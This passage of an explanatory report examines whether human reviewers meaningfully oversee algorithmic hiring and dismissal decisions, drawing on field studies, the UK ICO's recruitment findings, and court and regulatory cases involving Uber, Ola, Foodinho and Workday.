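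A balanced list may not contain the right people. The ratio compares men and women across all the CVs available online, without allowing for who was qualified for a particular job, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired. At least the more balanced lists did not attract fewer positive replies from candidates. Kaya works for Jobindex, and only he had access to the data.

### Recruiters who felt in control

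The Jobindex recruiters could see where the software's suggestions ended and their own search began. Generative AI makes that boundary harder to see, because recruiters use it to write the job description, the interview questions and the notes they later use to make a decision. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals about this work for *Resume-ing Control*, in hour-long sessions between September and December 2025.

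Nearly all of the recruiters felt they made the decisions. One used an AI agent that screened CVs and approved about 15% of applicants. She could move these applicants to an interview "almost blindly", but still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check the applicants her screening tool had filtered out.

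In other cases a person made the choice, but the AI determined what that person read. One recruiter had an AI tool summarise each interview and passed the summary to the hiring manager. A full transcript was available, but the recruiter said people very rarely looked at it. A hiring manager who reads only the summary, however carefully, may not know if it left out the applicant's best answer.

A director of recruitment described a mistake of this kind. His team had used an AI-generated scoring sheet without checking it properly, and its seventh item should not have been there. Nobody had asked the candidates about that item, and the team noticed it only after it had distorted the rankings. Anyone reviewing the scores one by one would have found that each followed the sheet correctly.

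Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring for this reason. Their finding complicates the legal tests, which depend on whether a person could change the software's decision. These recruiters could, but often the software made no decision and instead produced questions, criteria and summaries that had already narrowed what they would consider.

Some recruiters had little choice about using the tools. One company, for example, had made greater use of AI an annual goal for every department. Several recruiters described losing skills or never acquiring them, and the problem seemed worst among junior staff. One recruiter with a year's experience was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. These recruiters handle ordinary cases every day, so the loss of practice that Bainbridge feared in plant operators may begin well before an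 employer takes routine work away from them.

Recruiters also reacted against AI, mainly against applicants' use of it. They had grown suspicious of CVs that matched the job description too well, and one treated bold type as a warning sign. Some fell back on gut instinct and cultural fit, which they thought AI could not assess. Surati and colleagues warn that this could bring back the biases that many recruiters hoped the software would remove. In contrast, one chief executive had been reluctant to consider an applicant because a colleague already knew the applicant. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well in the assessments.

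Interviews like these can show how a reviewer loses influence, but not how often. The researchers looked for people who used generative AI in hiring, and 19 of the 22 interviewees were among 560 people they had approached on LinkedIn. They did not compare the recruiters' decisions with those the recruiters would have made without AI. Some recruiters' sense of control may have been justified, as one refused to use AI for screening at all.

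### Managers who overruled a test

A reviewer who disagrees with the software is at least exercising judgement, but that judgement may be worse than the software's. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) provides the best field evidence. It covers 15 companies that introduced a job test when hiring for simple, repetitive service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants completed the test as an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green (high potential), yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

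The researchers compared sites that had introduced the test with sites that had not yet done so, and estimated that it increased the time new employees stayed by about 25%. Longer stays matter to these employers because half of the employees whose jobs had ended had stayed 99 days or less, and the first weeks were paid training.

#### How they measured disagreement

Hoffman and colleagues count an "exception" each time a manager hires someone over an applicant with a better rating. They then divide the number of exceptions by the maximum possible with the same applicants and vacancies.

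Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Four greens remain unhired, so hiring the yellow applicant counts as four exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have produced the maximum of 18 exceptions, because each would have been hired ahead of six greens. The exception rate is 4 ÷ 18, or 22%.

The average rate in the study was 22%, the same as in the example, where one hire in three went against the test. The rate is therefore not the share of the test's recommendations that managers overruled.

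#### What happened when managers disagreed

The analysis of the period after testing began covers 91,000 hires by 445 managers. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter employment. A company whose managers all resembled the 10% who made the fewest exceptions could expect its new employees to stay about 15% longer than one whose managers all resembled the 10% who made the most.

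The managers might have had information that the test did not capture. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month but who were hired later. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could have been due to chance.

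At six companies that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays from new hires in return for faster work.

The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this is less likely, but that restriction may not have removed the problem entirely. Managers were also not randomly assigned different amounts of discretion.

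The study also cannot show that employers should remove managers from hiring. None of the companies is known to have hired strictly by the test, so the 25% improvement came from managers and the test together. The jobs were unusually uniform, and the managers seldom supervised the people they hired. A manager choosing a colleague for more varied work may know much more that a questionnaire misses. Length of employment also measures only what the employer gained, not whether the test or the managers treated applicants fairly.

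### AI that interviews while people decide

Software can also take over a time-consuming part of hiring and leave every decision to a person. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview, considered the results of a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

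The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The recruitment company PSG Global Solutions developed the voice agent and ran the process, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by humans, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Among the same number of applicants, 18% more started work and 17% more were still employed after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Since the increases in starts and in people still employed after 30 days were almost the same, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay a month as those hired after a human one.

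The AI seems to have helped by collecting better information. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that the voice agents were better than people at detecting signals relevant to hiring. Recruiters did not rely blindly on the interviews, and they gave the standardised test more weight when an AI had conducted the interview.

Keeping people in charge of the decisions took time. Recruiters spent about twice as long reviewing interviews led by the AI as those led by people, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, and technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. An employer using the voice agent to save money might be tempted to cut this review time, but the experiment provides no evidence that the results would hold with less review.

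In another set of field experiments, described in *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters shortlisted candidates using a CV and a score for it, while others also saw a report on an interview conducted by AI. Recruiters who saw the report chose people with weaker CV scores but stronger skills in the AI's assessment. The hiring managers who interviewed the shortlisted candidates did not know which recruiters had seen a report, so the report could not have directly influenced their verdicts.

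In both studies, as in routine review, a person considered each case. Unlike managers at the 15 companies, the reviewers also received new evidence about the applicant. A manager can follow or overrule a green or red rating, but the rating provides very little to consider.

### Caseworkers who almost never disagreed

Few organisations publish how often their staff overrule software. Poland's job centres are an exception, although their system allocated support for unemployed people rather than jobs. From 2014, caseworkers entered people's answers to a standard questionnaire, and software sorted each person into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from employment, were eligible for very little.

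Caseworkers could change the profile if they thought it was wrong. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that criticised the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), reported that caseworkers did so in 0.58% of cases. The reasons given for so few changes were lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government abolished it in 2019.

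Only the belief that the computer is objective is automation bias. A caseworker with no time probably accepted the profile without checking it, and one who feared a superior may have accepted a profile they knew was wrong.

The Polish figure may not apply to an employer's own staff. A caseworker who overrules a profile changes which courses or subsidies someone can get, while a manager who overrules a recommended dismissal keeps an employee and may have to defend that choice for months. The pressures on the manager could be stronger or weaker, but the same three reasons could apply to almost any reviewer who has a supervisor and more cases waiting.

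### What an override rate can reveal

A low override rate can come from accurate software or from an idle reviewer, and the records would look the same.

The rate does set a limit on how much good the reviewer can have done, because nobody corrects an error without changing a decision. If *o* is the override rate and *e* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, then:

share of errors corrected ≤ *o* ÷ *e*

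If the software was wrong in 0.6% of cases, Poland's override rate of 0.58% could mean that caseworkers corrected nearly every error. If it was wrong in 5%, they corrected at most 12% of its errors. Their review could therefore have been effective only if the software was extraordinarily accurate. That seems unlikely, because it sorted people with complicated lives into three groups using a short questionnaire, but the override rate alone cannot rule it out.

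#### When a high rate means worse decisions

Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to explain why frequent disagreement is ambiguous too. A manager's satisfaction with hiring someone is:

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the employer, and *b* is anything else that influences the manager, such as a shared hobby or a misleading first impression. The number *k* runs from 0, for a manager who responds only to *a*, to 1, for one who responds only to *b*. The manager also has some private information about *a*, perhaps from the interview.

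Managers overrule the test more often when *k* is higher, and also when their private information is better. A manager who overrules it 20% of the time could therefore be an excellent judge of people or a prejudiced one, and only the results can show which. If the managers who overrule most also make the best hires, they probably know something useful, but in the companies studied they made the worst hires.

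For a yes-or-no decision, the effect of overriding depends on the share of overrides that are right, *q*. Each right override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so the net reduction in errors, as a share of all decisions, is:

*o*(2*q* − 1)

If a reviewer changes 1,000 of 10,000 decisions and 70% of the changes are right, 700 errors disappear and 300 new ones appear, leaving 400 fewer errors. If only 40% are right, there are 200 more errors than before, and making more changes at that rate would add still more. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment who had the 85% accurate AI also added more errors than they removed, since only about 8 in 26 of their overrides were right.

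An employer that sets a target for overrides to show that its reviewers are paying attention could make its decisions worse, because reviewers can meet the target by changing borderline cases at random. Agreement with the software also doesn't prove that the software was right. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) make the same point about using human agreement as the standard of truth.

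#### Influence that the rate leaves out

People sometimes disagree with a system without overriding it. Jobindex's recruiters skipped the recommendations for 37% of the vacancies studied, and a log of accepted and rejected suggestions would not include their opinions of those recommendations. A caseworker who dislikes a result could ask a question again and enter a more convenient answer.

The rate also does not measure influence that comes before the software's output. Whether the recruitment team with the faulty scoring sheet changed a few scores or none, the rate would not have revealed the item that nobody had noticed.

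An override rate is more useful alongside other records. A sudden fall in the rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking cases, especially if they also spend less time on each one. Large differences between reviewers with similar cases suggest that some are too compliant or others too confident. To find out which, the employer needs to track what happened to the people concerned, as Hoffman and colleagues did with applicants hired later, or test reviewers on cases with known errors.

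### What employers say in surveys

Surveys cover many more employers than these studies do, but they record what people say rather than what they do. The recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues show how far honest accounts can differ from practice.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms how important it was that a person critically review AI-generated results. The survey described either simple, standardised work, such as maintaining data, or work that needed professional judgement. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers rated the importance of human review at 4.32 for the simple work and about 0.15 higher for the work that needed judgement.

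Managers wanted checks almost as much for simple tasks as for difficult ones, which is some evidence against the idea that people should stop checking routine output. However, the questions were about work that entry-level employees might do, not decisions about hiring or dismissing them. The scenario was also hypothetical, so a manager could call human review very important without having to pay anyone to do it. About one in eight of the firms contacted are in the final sample, and large firms are overrepresented.

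Polls on automatic rejection and dismissal need even more caution, because their sponsors often have a commercial interest in the subject. For example, a Resume Builder survey found that managers widely used AI for layoffs and terminations. The company helps people write CVs and benefits from attention to the subject.

SHRM, which asked HR professionals about automatic filtering, is a membership association, not a software vendor, but its question covers very different practices. An employer that rejects people without a legally required licence could answer yes, and so could one that rejects everyone below a certain personality score. Neither poll can show how often a person reviewed the case before the rejection, or whether a review would have made any difference.

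### Evidence on the crisis-judgement role

None of these studies examines employment decisions where people were kept only for strategy and emergencies. In nearly all of them, people handled ordinary cases, though some looked at them only briefly. The recruiter whose AI agent approved 15% of applicants comes closest, because she seems to have taken little part in rejecting the rest. But the agent sent her its most promising applicants for the next stage, not its doubtful cases, and she still dealt with applicants every day.

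Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on AI in recruitment, and none established that a system could safely make the final employment decision by itself. They chose the works to illustrate how the field had developed and do not claim to cover all of it, so a relevant study may exist outside their sample.

The Jobindex data suggest what an employer might lose by withdrawing people from routine work. If the software had contacted its own top recommendations, women's chances relative to men's would have been 0.70, instead of the 0.81 or 0.85 that recruiters achieved. This estimate covers only the cases people would no longer see and does not measure how well they would handle the cases that still reached them.

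## What regulators and courts found when they examined the reviewer

Researchers usually see only what an employer agrees to show them, but regulators and courts can ask a company to prove that a person considered a decision. A company that cannot may have to pay. Uber and many UK employers could show that people were involved in the process, but had much more difficulty showing what those people did.

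### UK employers who thought the software only advised

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that talked to the UK regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought a person decided every case and the software only supported the decision. They generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and to choose by hand who advanced to the next stage.

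The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO concluded that many employers that automate recruitment are likely making solely automated decisions.

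An employer that leaves a decision to software must tell applicants and let them ask for a person to intervene. Employers that mistakenly believed a manager was deciding had not set up these safeguards, so a low-scoring applicant could get neither the manager's attention nor the protections that should have replaced it. Many of these employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on.

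#### Red, amber and green

In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager properly reviews some candidates but not others. A tool gives each candidate an overall score of red, amber or green, and the manager can also open the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all of the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager makes them.

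Suppose 300 people apply, and the tool marks 60 green, 90 amber and 150 red. The manager carefully reads the answers of all 60 green candidates and 30 of the amber ones, invites 40 of those 90 people to interview and rejects everyone else. Of the 260 people rejected, 210, or about four-fifths, were turned down without anyone considering their applications, although the employer's records would show that a trained manager made all 300 decisions. The ICO's example does not settle the status of the amber candidates whose answers the manager never opened, but the same reasoning should apply to them.

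The manager is clearly not following the software blindly, since with only 40 invitations to give, they must have turned down at least 20 of the 60 green candidates. But all the real disagreement is with favourable scores. The manager may notice a weak candidate marked green but will not notice a strong one marked red, so the review can remove people from the shortlist but almost never add anyone to it. An employer that counted disagreements would see a respectable number and could easily miss that none of them had helped a red candidate.

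The ICO says employers can fix this either by having someone properly consider every candidate at that stage or by accepting that the software decides and providing the safeguards. The first option uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. The ICO noticed this tension most when employers were rejecting candidates.

#### How far the findings go

The ICO describes its work as voluntary engagement and "not an audit or investigation". It looked at how employers organised recruitment but did not measure the results, and it does not name the employers or tools. Nobody knows whether the red candidates would have done well in the job. The report uses words such as "most" and "many" without giving numbers, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate for UK employers.

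Relying on volunteers could have biased the findings in either direction. An employer that knew its reviews were poor had reason to decline, which would make the volunteers look better than average. But the ICO was looking for employers that automate recruitment, and those probably make more automated rejections than a typical firm. The regulator also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That figure fits the ICO's findings, but it comes from a company that sells recruitment technology, and like SHRM's figure, it may include rejections under fixed rules.

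Some press coverage made the findings sound more severe. Tech Times (2026) reported that the ICO had written to "16 named organisations" likely to be operating outside the rules, under a heading that said most of the employers audited were already non-compliant. The ICO's own announcement, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), says that it wrote to 16 organisations "likely to be using ADM [automated decision-making] to make decisions about candidates" and that they have committed to acting on its recommendations. The announcement does not name them, nor does it accuse them of breaking the law, since employers may use automated decisions if they provide the safeguards. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) gives the same account.

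The ICO's 2024 audits were of companies that develop and supply recruitment tools, to which it made almost 300 recommendations. Neither announcement describes what the 16 organisations have changed since making their commitment.

### Uber's two reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined a reviewer more closely than the ICO did, because Uber had to defend specific decisions about individual drivers. Drivers, most of them from the UK, had asked Uber and its competitor Ola to explain the algorithms that affected their work. Both companies ran their European operations from the Netherlands, so the drivers sued there. The court gave three judgments on 4 April 2023, including one on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud.

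On paper, Uber's process was stricter than most. Its software looked for possible fraud, and a specialised risk team then took over. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling in the case, Uber deactivated a driver only after two members of that team agreed. The district court accepted in 2021 that software alone did not make these decisions.

Defending the same process on appeal, Uber said that one or more members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown their work to be much more than a purely symbolic act, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and used the conversation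 to decide whether to make the block permanent.

Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, also reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence. The final paragraph of WageIndicator's summary says instead that every case had involved meaningful human intervention, but that was the district court's view in 2021 and conflicts with the rest of the summary.

The court found that Uber had not proved that the staff in Kraków considered the evidence, but it did not establish that they had ignored it. Uber continued to insist that trained staff had reviewed the accounts, which could be true without contradicting the judgment. The court also did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. Because the GDPR makes the company responsible for ensuring that human involvement is real, a careful reviewer who leaves no record is in the same position as one who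 approves everything.

#### Ola's scores and penalties

In Ola's case, the district court found in 2021 that the company's software had imposed certain deductions and penalties on drivers' pay without human involvement. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a court had found that workers were subject to automated decision-making as the GDPR defines it.

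On appeal, the drivers sought information about how Ola allocated journeys, their "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score", according to WageIndicator. The court granted most of their requests. A fraud score can affect a driver long before anyone proposes to dismiss them, and reviewers may never see it as a decision.

#### A right that depends on the answer

Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers, presents the judgments as a wide-ranging victory in its statement *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023). Metikoš (2023) calls them a partial victory in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note on all three judgments. The court ruled that companies must disclose the factors behind an automated decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola could not refuse outright by claiming trade secrets.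 But the court rejected one driver's request and limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone.

Metikoš objects that an algorithm may have a crucial influence even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that the Austrian regulator interpreted the same right more broadly in 2020. Under the narrow reading, a driver who suspects that the human review was a sham is entitled to the explanation only if it was one, but needs information about the decision to prove it. The judgment on deactivation eased this problem because the court expected Uber to supply the proof. If drivers had needed to prove what happened inside an office in Kraków, they would almost certainly have lost.

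The drivers did not get their information promptly even after they won. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply in the cases of two drivers, one British and one Portuguese, plus €4,000 for each further day. The penalties were for withholding an explanation and did not compensate the drivers for unfair dismissal, which the court had not considered.

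#### The block that came before the review

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated decisions to block drivers. The case began with a complaint in France by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the findings. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, and blocked others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The regulators found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

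Uber disputes part of this. As Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also said it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and excludes temporary suspensions. The regulator has not published the total number of drivers affected.

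*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the events took place between 2018 and 2022 and that, according to the authority, Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber is appealing, so both the amount of the fine and the findings could change. PPC Land also cites a May 2026 analysis, which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

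For drivers suspected of fraud, the judgment and the fine together describe something close to a crisis-judgement role. Software imposed a temporary block, and by Uber's account its risk team then took up the cases that might end in permanent exclusion. (For low ratings, the regulators found that software alone made even the permanent deactivations.) Having a specialist team and an escalation trigger for fraud cases was not enough in either proceeding. The regulator objected that no person had considered the temporary blocks before drivers lost their income, and the court objected that Uber could not show that its risk team had added anything to the later decisions.

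### Foodinho's automated messages

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, which runs the delivery app Glovo in Italy. The first fine, €2.6 million in 2021, concerned software that rated riders and affected their access to work. The authority found that Foodinho had no proper procedures for riders to obtain human intervention, give their own view or contest decisions, including those that excluded them from jobs.

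The second case began after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old student, died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery for Glovo. The platform then sent an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for not complying with its terms and conditions. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative, and in November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It again found that the company had made automated decisions without ensuring that riders could reach a person and contest the decisions. It ordered Foodinho, among other things, to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account.

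Foodinho's case is less useful than Uber's for judging the quality of a review, because the main fault was the lack of access to one. But the message to Galassi, who could not appeal, shows why an appeal is a poor substitute for having someone check first. An escalation trigger might not have helped either, since abandoning an order and having an accident can look much the same in the data. Someone who telephoned before closing the account would have found out which had happened.

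### Workday and the 1:50 a.m. rejection

A federal court in California has not yet found in *Mobley v. Workday* that software rejects applicants without human involvement, although people often cite the case as proof that it does. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has depression and anxiety, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform and that all of them rejected him. According to Tech Times, some rejections reached him less than an hour after he applied, including one at 1:50 a.m.

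Workday denies the claims. The court has so far made procedural rulings:

- **July 2024.** Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an "agent" of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated traditional screening work to its software. She rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.
- **May 2025.** She conditionally certified a collective action under the federal law against age discrimination, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join the case.
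- **March 2026.** She rejected Workday's argument that this law does not protect job applicants.

A judge considering a motion to dismiss asks whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. Conditional certification lets a group pursue its claims together but does not establish that the claims are right. The National Law Review's September 2026 account reports no decision on whether Workday's tools discriminated or on who rejected Mobley.

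If the timing is as he describes, the 1:50 a.m. email is good evidence that nobody read that application carefully. It is much weaker evidence that an AI score caused the rejection, because a wrong answer to a "kill question" would also produce an instant rejection at any hour.

Evidence about human reviewers may become important later in the case. If employers' records show that recruiters considered the applications and made their own choices, it will be harder to argue that the employers had delegated screening to Workday. Records showing that recruiters saw only the applicants the software favoured would strengthen that argument. But the case concerns discrimination, so whether a recruiter saw Mobley's applications would not by itself decide it.

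An older American case had clearer facts but also ended without a ruling on them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. According to the agency's complaint, an applicant discovered the rule by submitting the same application with two different dates of birth and being offered an interview only under the more recent one. Few rejected applicants would think to try this, and it works only when changing a single fact changes the result.

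### What counted as proof

The companies mostly offered descriptions of a process, while the authorities wanted evidence of what happened to individual people.

| Decision examined | What the organisation relied on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections by UK employers | Managers viewed a dashboard and selected candidates by hand | Proof that managers considered low-scoring candidates |
| Uber's deactivations for alleged fraud | Risk-team staff investigated each signal | Contact with the drivers, and examples or figures showing that review affected the result |
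| Uber's automatic blocks | Company policies provided for human review and disputes | A person who considered the case before the block |
| Foodinho's automated decisions about riders | An automated system with standard messages | A proper way to reach a person and contest the decision |

Regulators and courts gave little weight to a written rule by itself. The manager in the ICO's case study was trained to review every score, and Uber's process required two people to agree. Both rules may have been written in good faith, but an authority examining a decision needs to know what the reviewer actually did.

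A reviewer's click does not show whether they weighed the case. Requiring a second reviewer to agree, as Uber did, does not solve this. Two people who both accept the software's signal without looking further will always agree, so Uber's requirement could have made rubber-stamping look like strong consensus.

#### Evidence that could have changed the result

The Amsterdam judgment best indicates what evidence a company might bring to court. Uber could have produced cases in which a driver explained a suspicious journey and the risk team restored the account. For example, a driver whose route looked like a deliberate detour might have shown that the road was closed. A record of that conversation would have shown what new information the reviewer obtained and that the reviewer had the power to act on it.

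Figures on how often review changed the outcome would also have helped Uber. If the risk team had considered 1,000 drivers and restored 150 accounts after hearing from them, its review could hardly have been called a symbolic act. Those figures would not prove that the reviewers had decided correctly, or that they had considered the other 850 cases with the same care. They would show only that review could lead to a different result, but Uber had no evidence even of that.

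Contact with the affected person matters particularly for accusations such as fraud, because the data that led the software to flag someone will usually look just as suspicious to a reviewer who reads nothing else. Reviewers of job applications may not need to speak to every candidate, since the recruiter in the ICO's example of meaningful involvement only reads each candidate's material. But that example is hypothetical, and no employer in these cases proved that its recruiters work this way.

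None of these authorities published how long a reviewer had spent on each decision, although the ICO's description of a manager who "only" glances at red candidates suggests that it considers brevity relevant. Very short times would be strong evidence against a company, because nobody can read a page of answers in two seconds. Longer times would be weaker evidence in its favour, since a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it.

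A reviewer's reasons are useful if they refer to the case. A note that a driver's explanation did not match the GPS record at least shows that someone compared the two, whereas "Approved after review" could appear under any decision. The power to reverse a decision needs similar evidence, because a job description can grant authority that nobody uses. The Dutch regulator took this position in draft guidance in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the guidance expects reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the software and to use it when warranted.

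The two Amsterdam courts reached opposite conclusions about the same risk team. The first accepted that two employees had to agree, while the second asked what their agreement had involved. A company that designs its process to show that two employees agreed may be unable to explain what that involved several years later, when the staff have left and only the result is on record.

### Why disputed cases are not typical

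These cases can show how human review fails, but not how often it fails. Complaints are more likely when something has gone wrong, so even accurate findings would not be representative of employers in general.

Suppose that 1,000 employers use a reviewer, and that the review is a sham at 100 of them. If disputes at 10% of those 100 employers and 1% of the other 900 reach a regulator or court, there will be 10 cases from the employers with sham reviews and 9 from the others. More than half of the cases would then involve sham reviews, although only 10% of the employers had them.

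Some failures may also never reach regulators or courts. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. People who do not know about the right are unlikely to complain when a company denies it. Others may know their rights but never learn that software made the decision. If only one in 10,000 employers running sham reviews of job applications faced a dispute, a thousand employers could run them without producing a single case.

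The cases that did surface did so in unusual circumstances. A union and a data rights group supported the drivers in Amsterdam, and a human rights organisation collected the complaints from France. The second Foodinho investigation followed a death that had been in the news. Mobley had applied for enough jobs through one company's platform to suspect a pattern, which he could not have done after a single rejection.

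Platform drivers are also overrepresented in these cases, because a blocked account is much harder to overlook than a wrongful rejection. The lack of similar judgments about conventional employers is therefore weak evidence that their reviewers do better, especially in early recruitment, where the ICO saw many low-scoring candidates' applications go unread.

The European data protection authorities' joint action on recruitment in 2027 could provide better evidence. Privacy Track expects the authorities to test whether human review is real, whatever employers call their tools. The results will be most informative if the authorities choose some employers at random, ask for the files of rejected applicants as well as successful ones, and publish how many reviews they examined.

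## How oversight roles are designed and tested

An employer that wants a reviewer to correct wrong decisions has to design a job that makes this possible, then check whether the reviewer does it. Researchers have written a good deal about how to design such jobs, but they have tested very little of this advice in hiring or dismissal decisions, so much of it rests on general reasoning or on experiments with other tasks.

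### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identify four conditions, all of which a reviewer must meet to achieve it. The employment examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Condition | What the reviewer must have | How a reviewer might lack it |
|---|---|---|
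| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The rejection email goes out before anyone opens the file |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose a response | The reviewer sees a score but not the applicant's answers |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive and act on their own decision | The reviewer has approved similar cases for six hours |
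| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | The reviewer's bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly |

A formal power doesn't count if it has no effect in practice. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options."

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A specialist who never saw a case had no epistemic access to it, so a company that blames the specialist is blaming the wrong person.

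Employers may find the fourth condition the hardest to meet. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. The volunteers in the European Commission's study had apparently put their employer's interests first. The EU's AI Act does little about this because it regulates people's actions rather than their intentions.

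*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research into job design, recommends making the work motivating, so that reviewers see their contribution as meaningful. This is difficult if the job is mostly waiting for an emergency.

### A hiring example with three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns conditions like these into a template that an employer can fill in. For monitoring, the template covers whether the right information is available and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, it covers whether the overseer is able to act and whether a workable action exists. The paper also divides the work into real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight of legal duties.

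One of their examples is software that assesses recorded job interviews. Applicants film themselves answering questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the rating to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, but may ignore it.

The known weakness is transcription. Poor audio leads to mistakes in the transcript, more so when English isn't the applicant's first language, and those mistakes can lower the rating. Suppose an applicant with a cheap microphone and a strong accent gives a good answer and receives 35%. Under the template, the case would proceed as follows:

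1. A warning tool alerts the hiring manager to the poor audio or a high rate of transcription errors.
2. The manager disregards the rating, watches the video and assesses the applicant independently.
3. The manager reports the problem to a technician, who checks whether ratings have shifted for particular groups of applicants.
4. A compliance officer decides whether the pattern amounts to unfair treatment.
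5. If it does, either the technician or the compliance officer can stop the rating module.

This division of work helps because a manager cannot tell from one low rating whether the applicant is weak or the software marks down non-native speakers. Only someone who compares many ratings would discover that bias.

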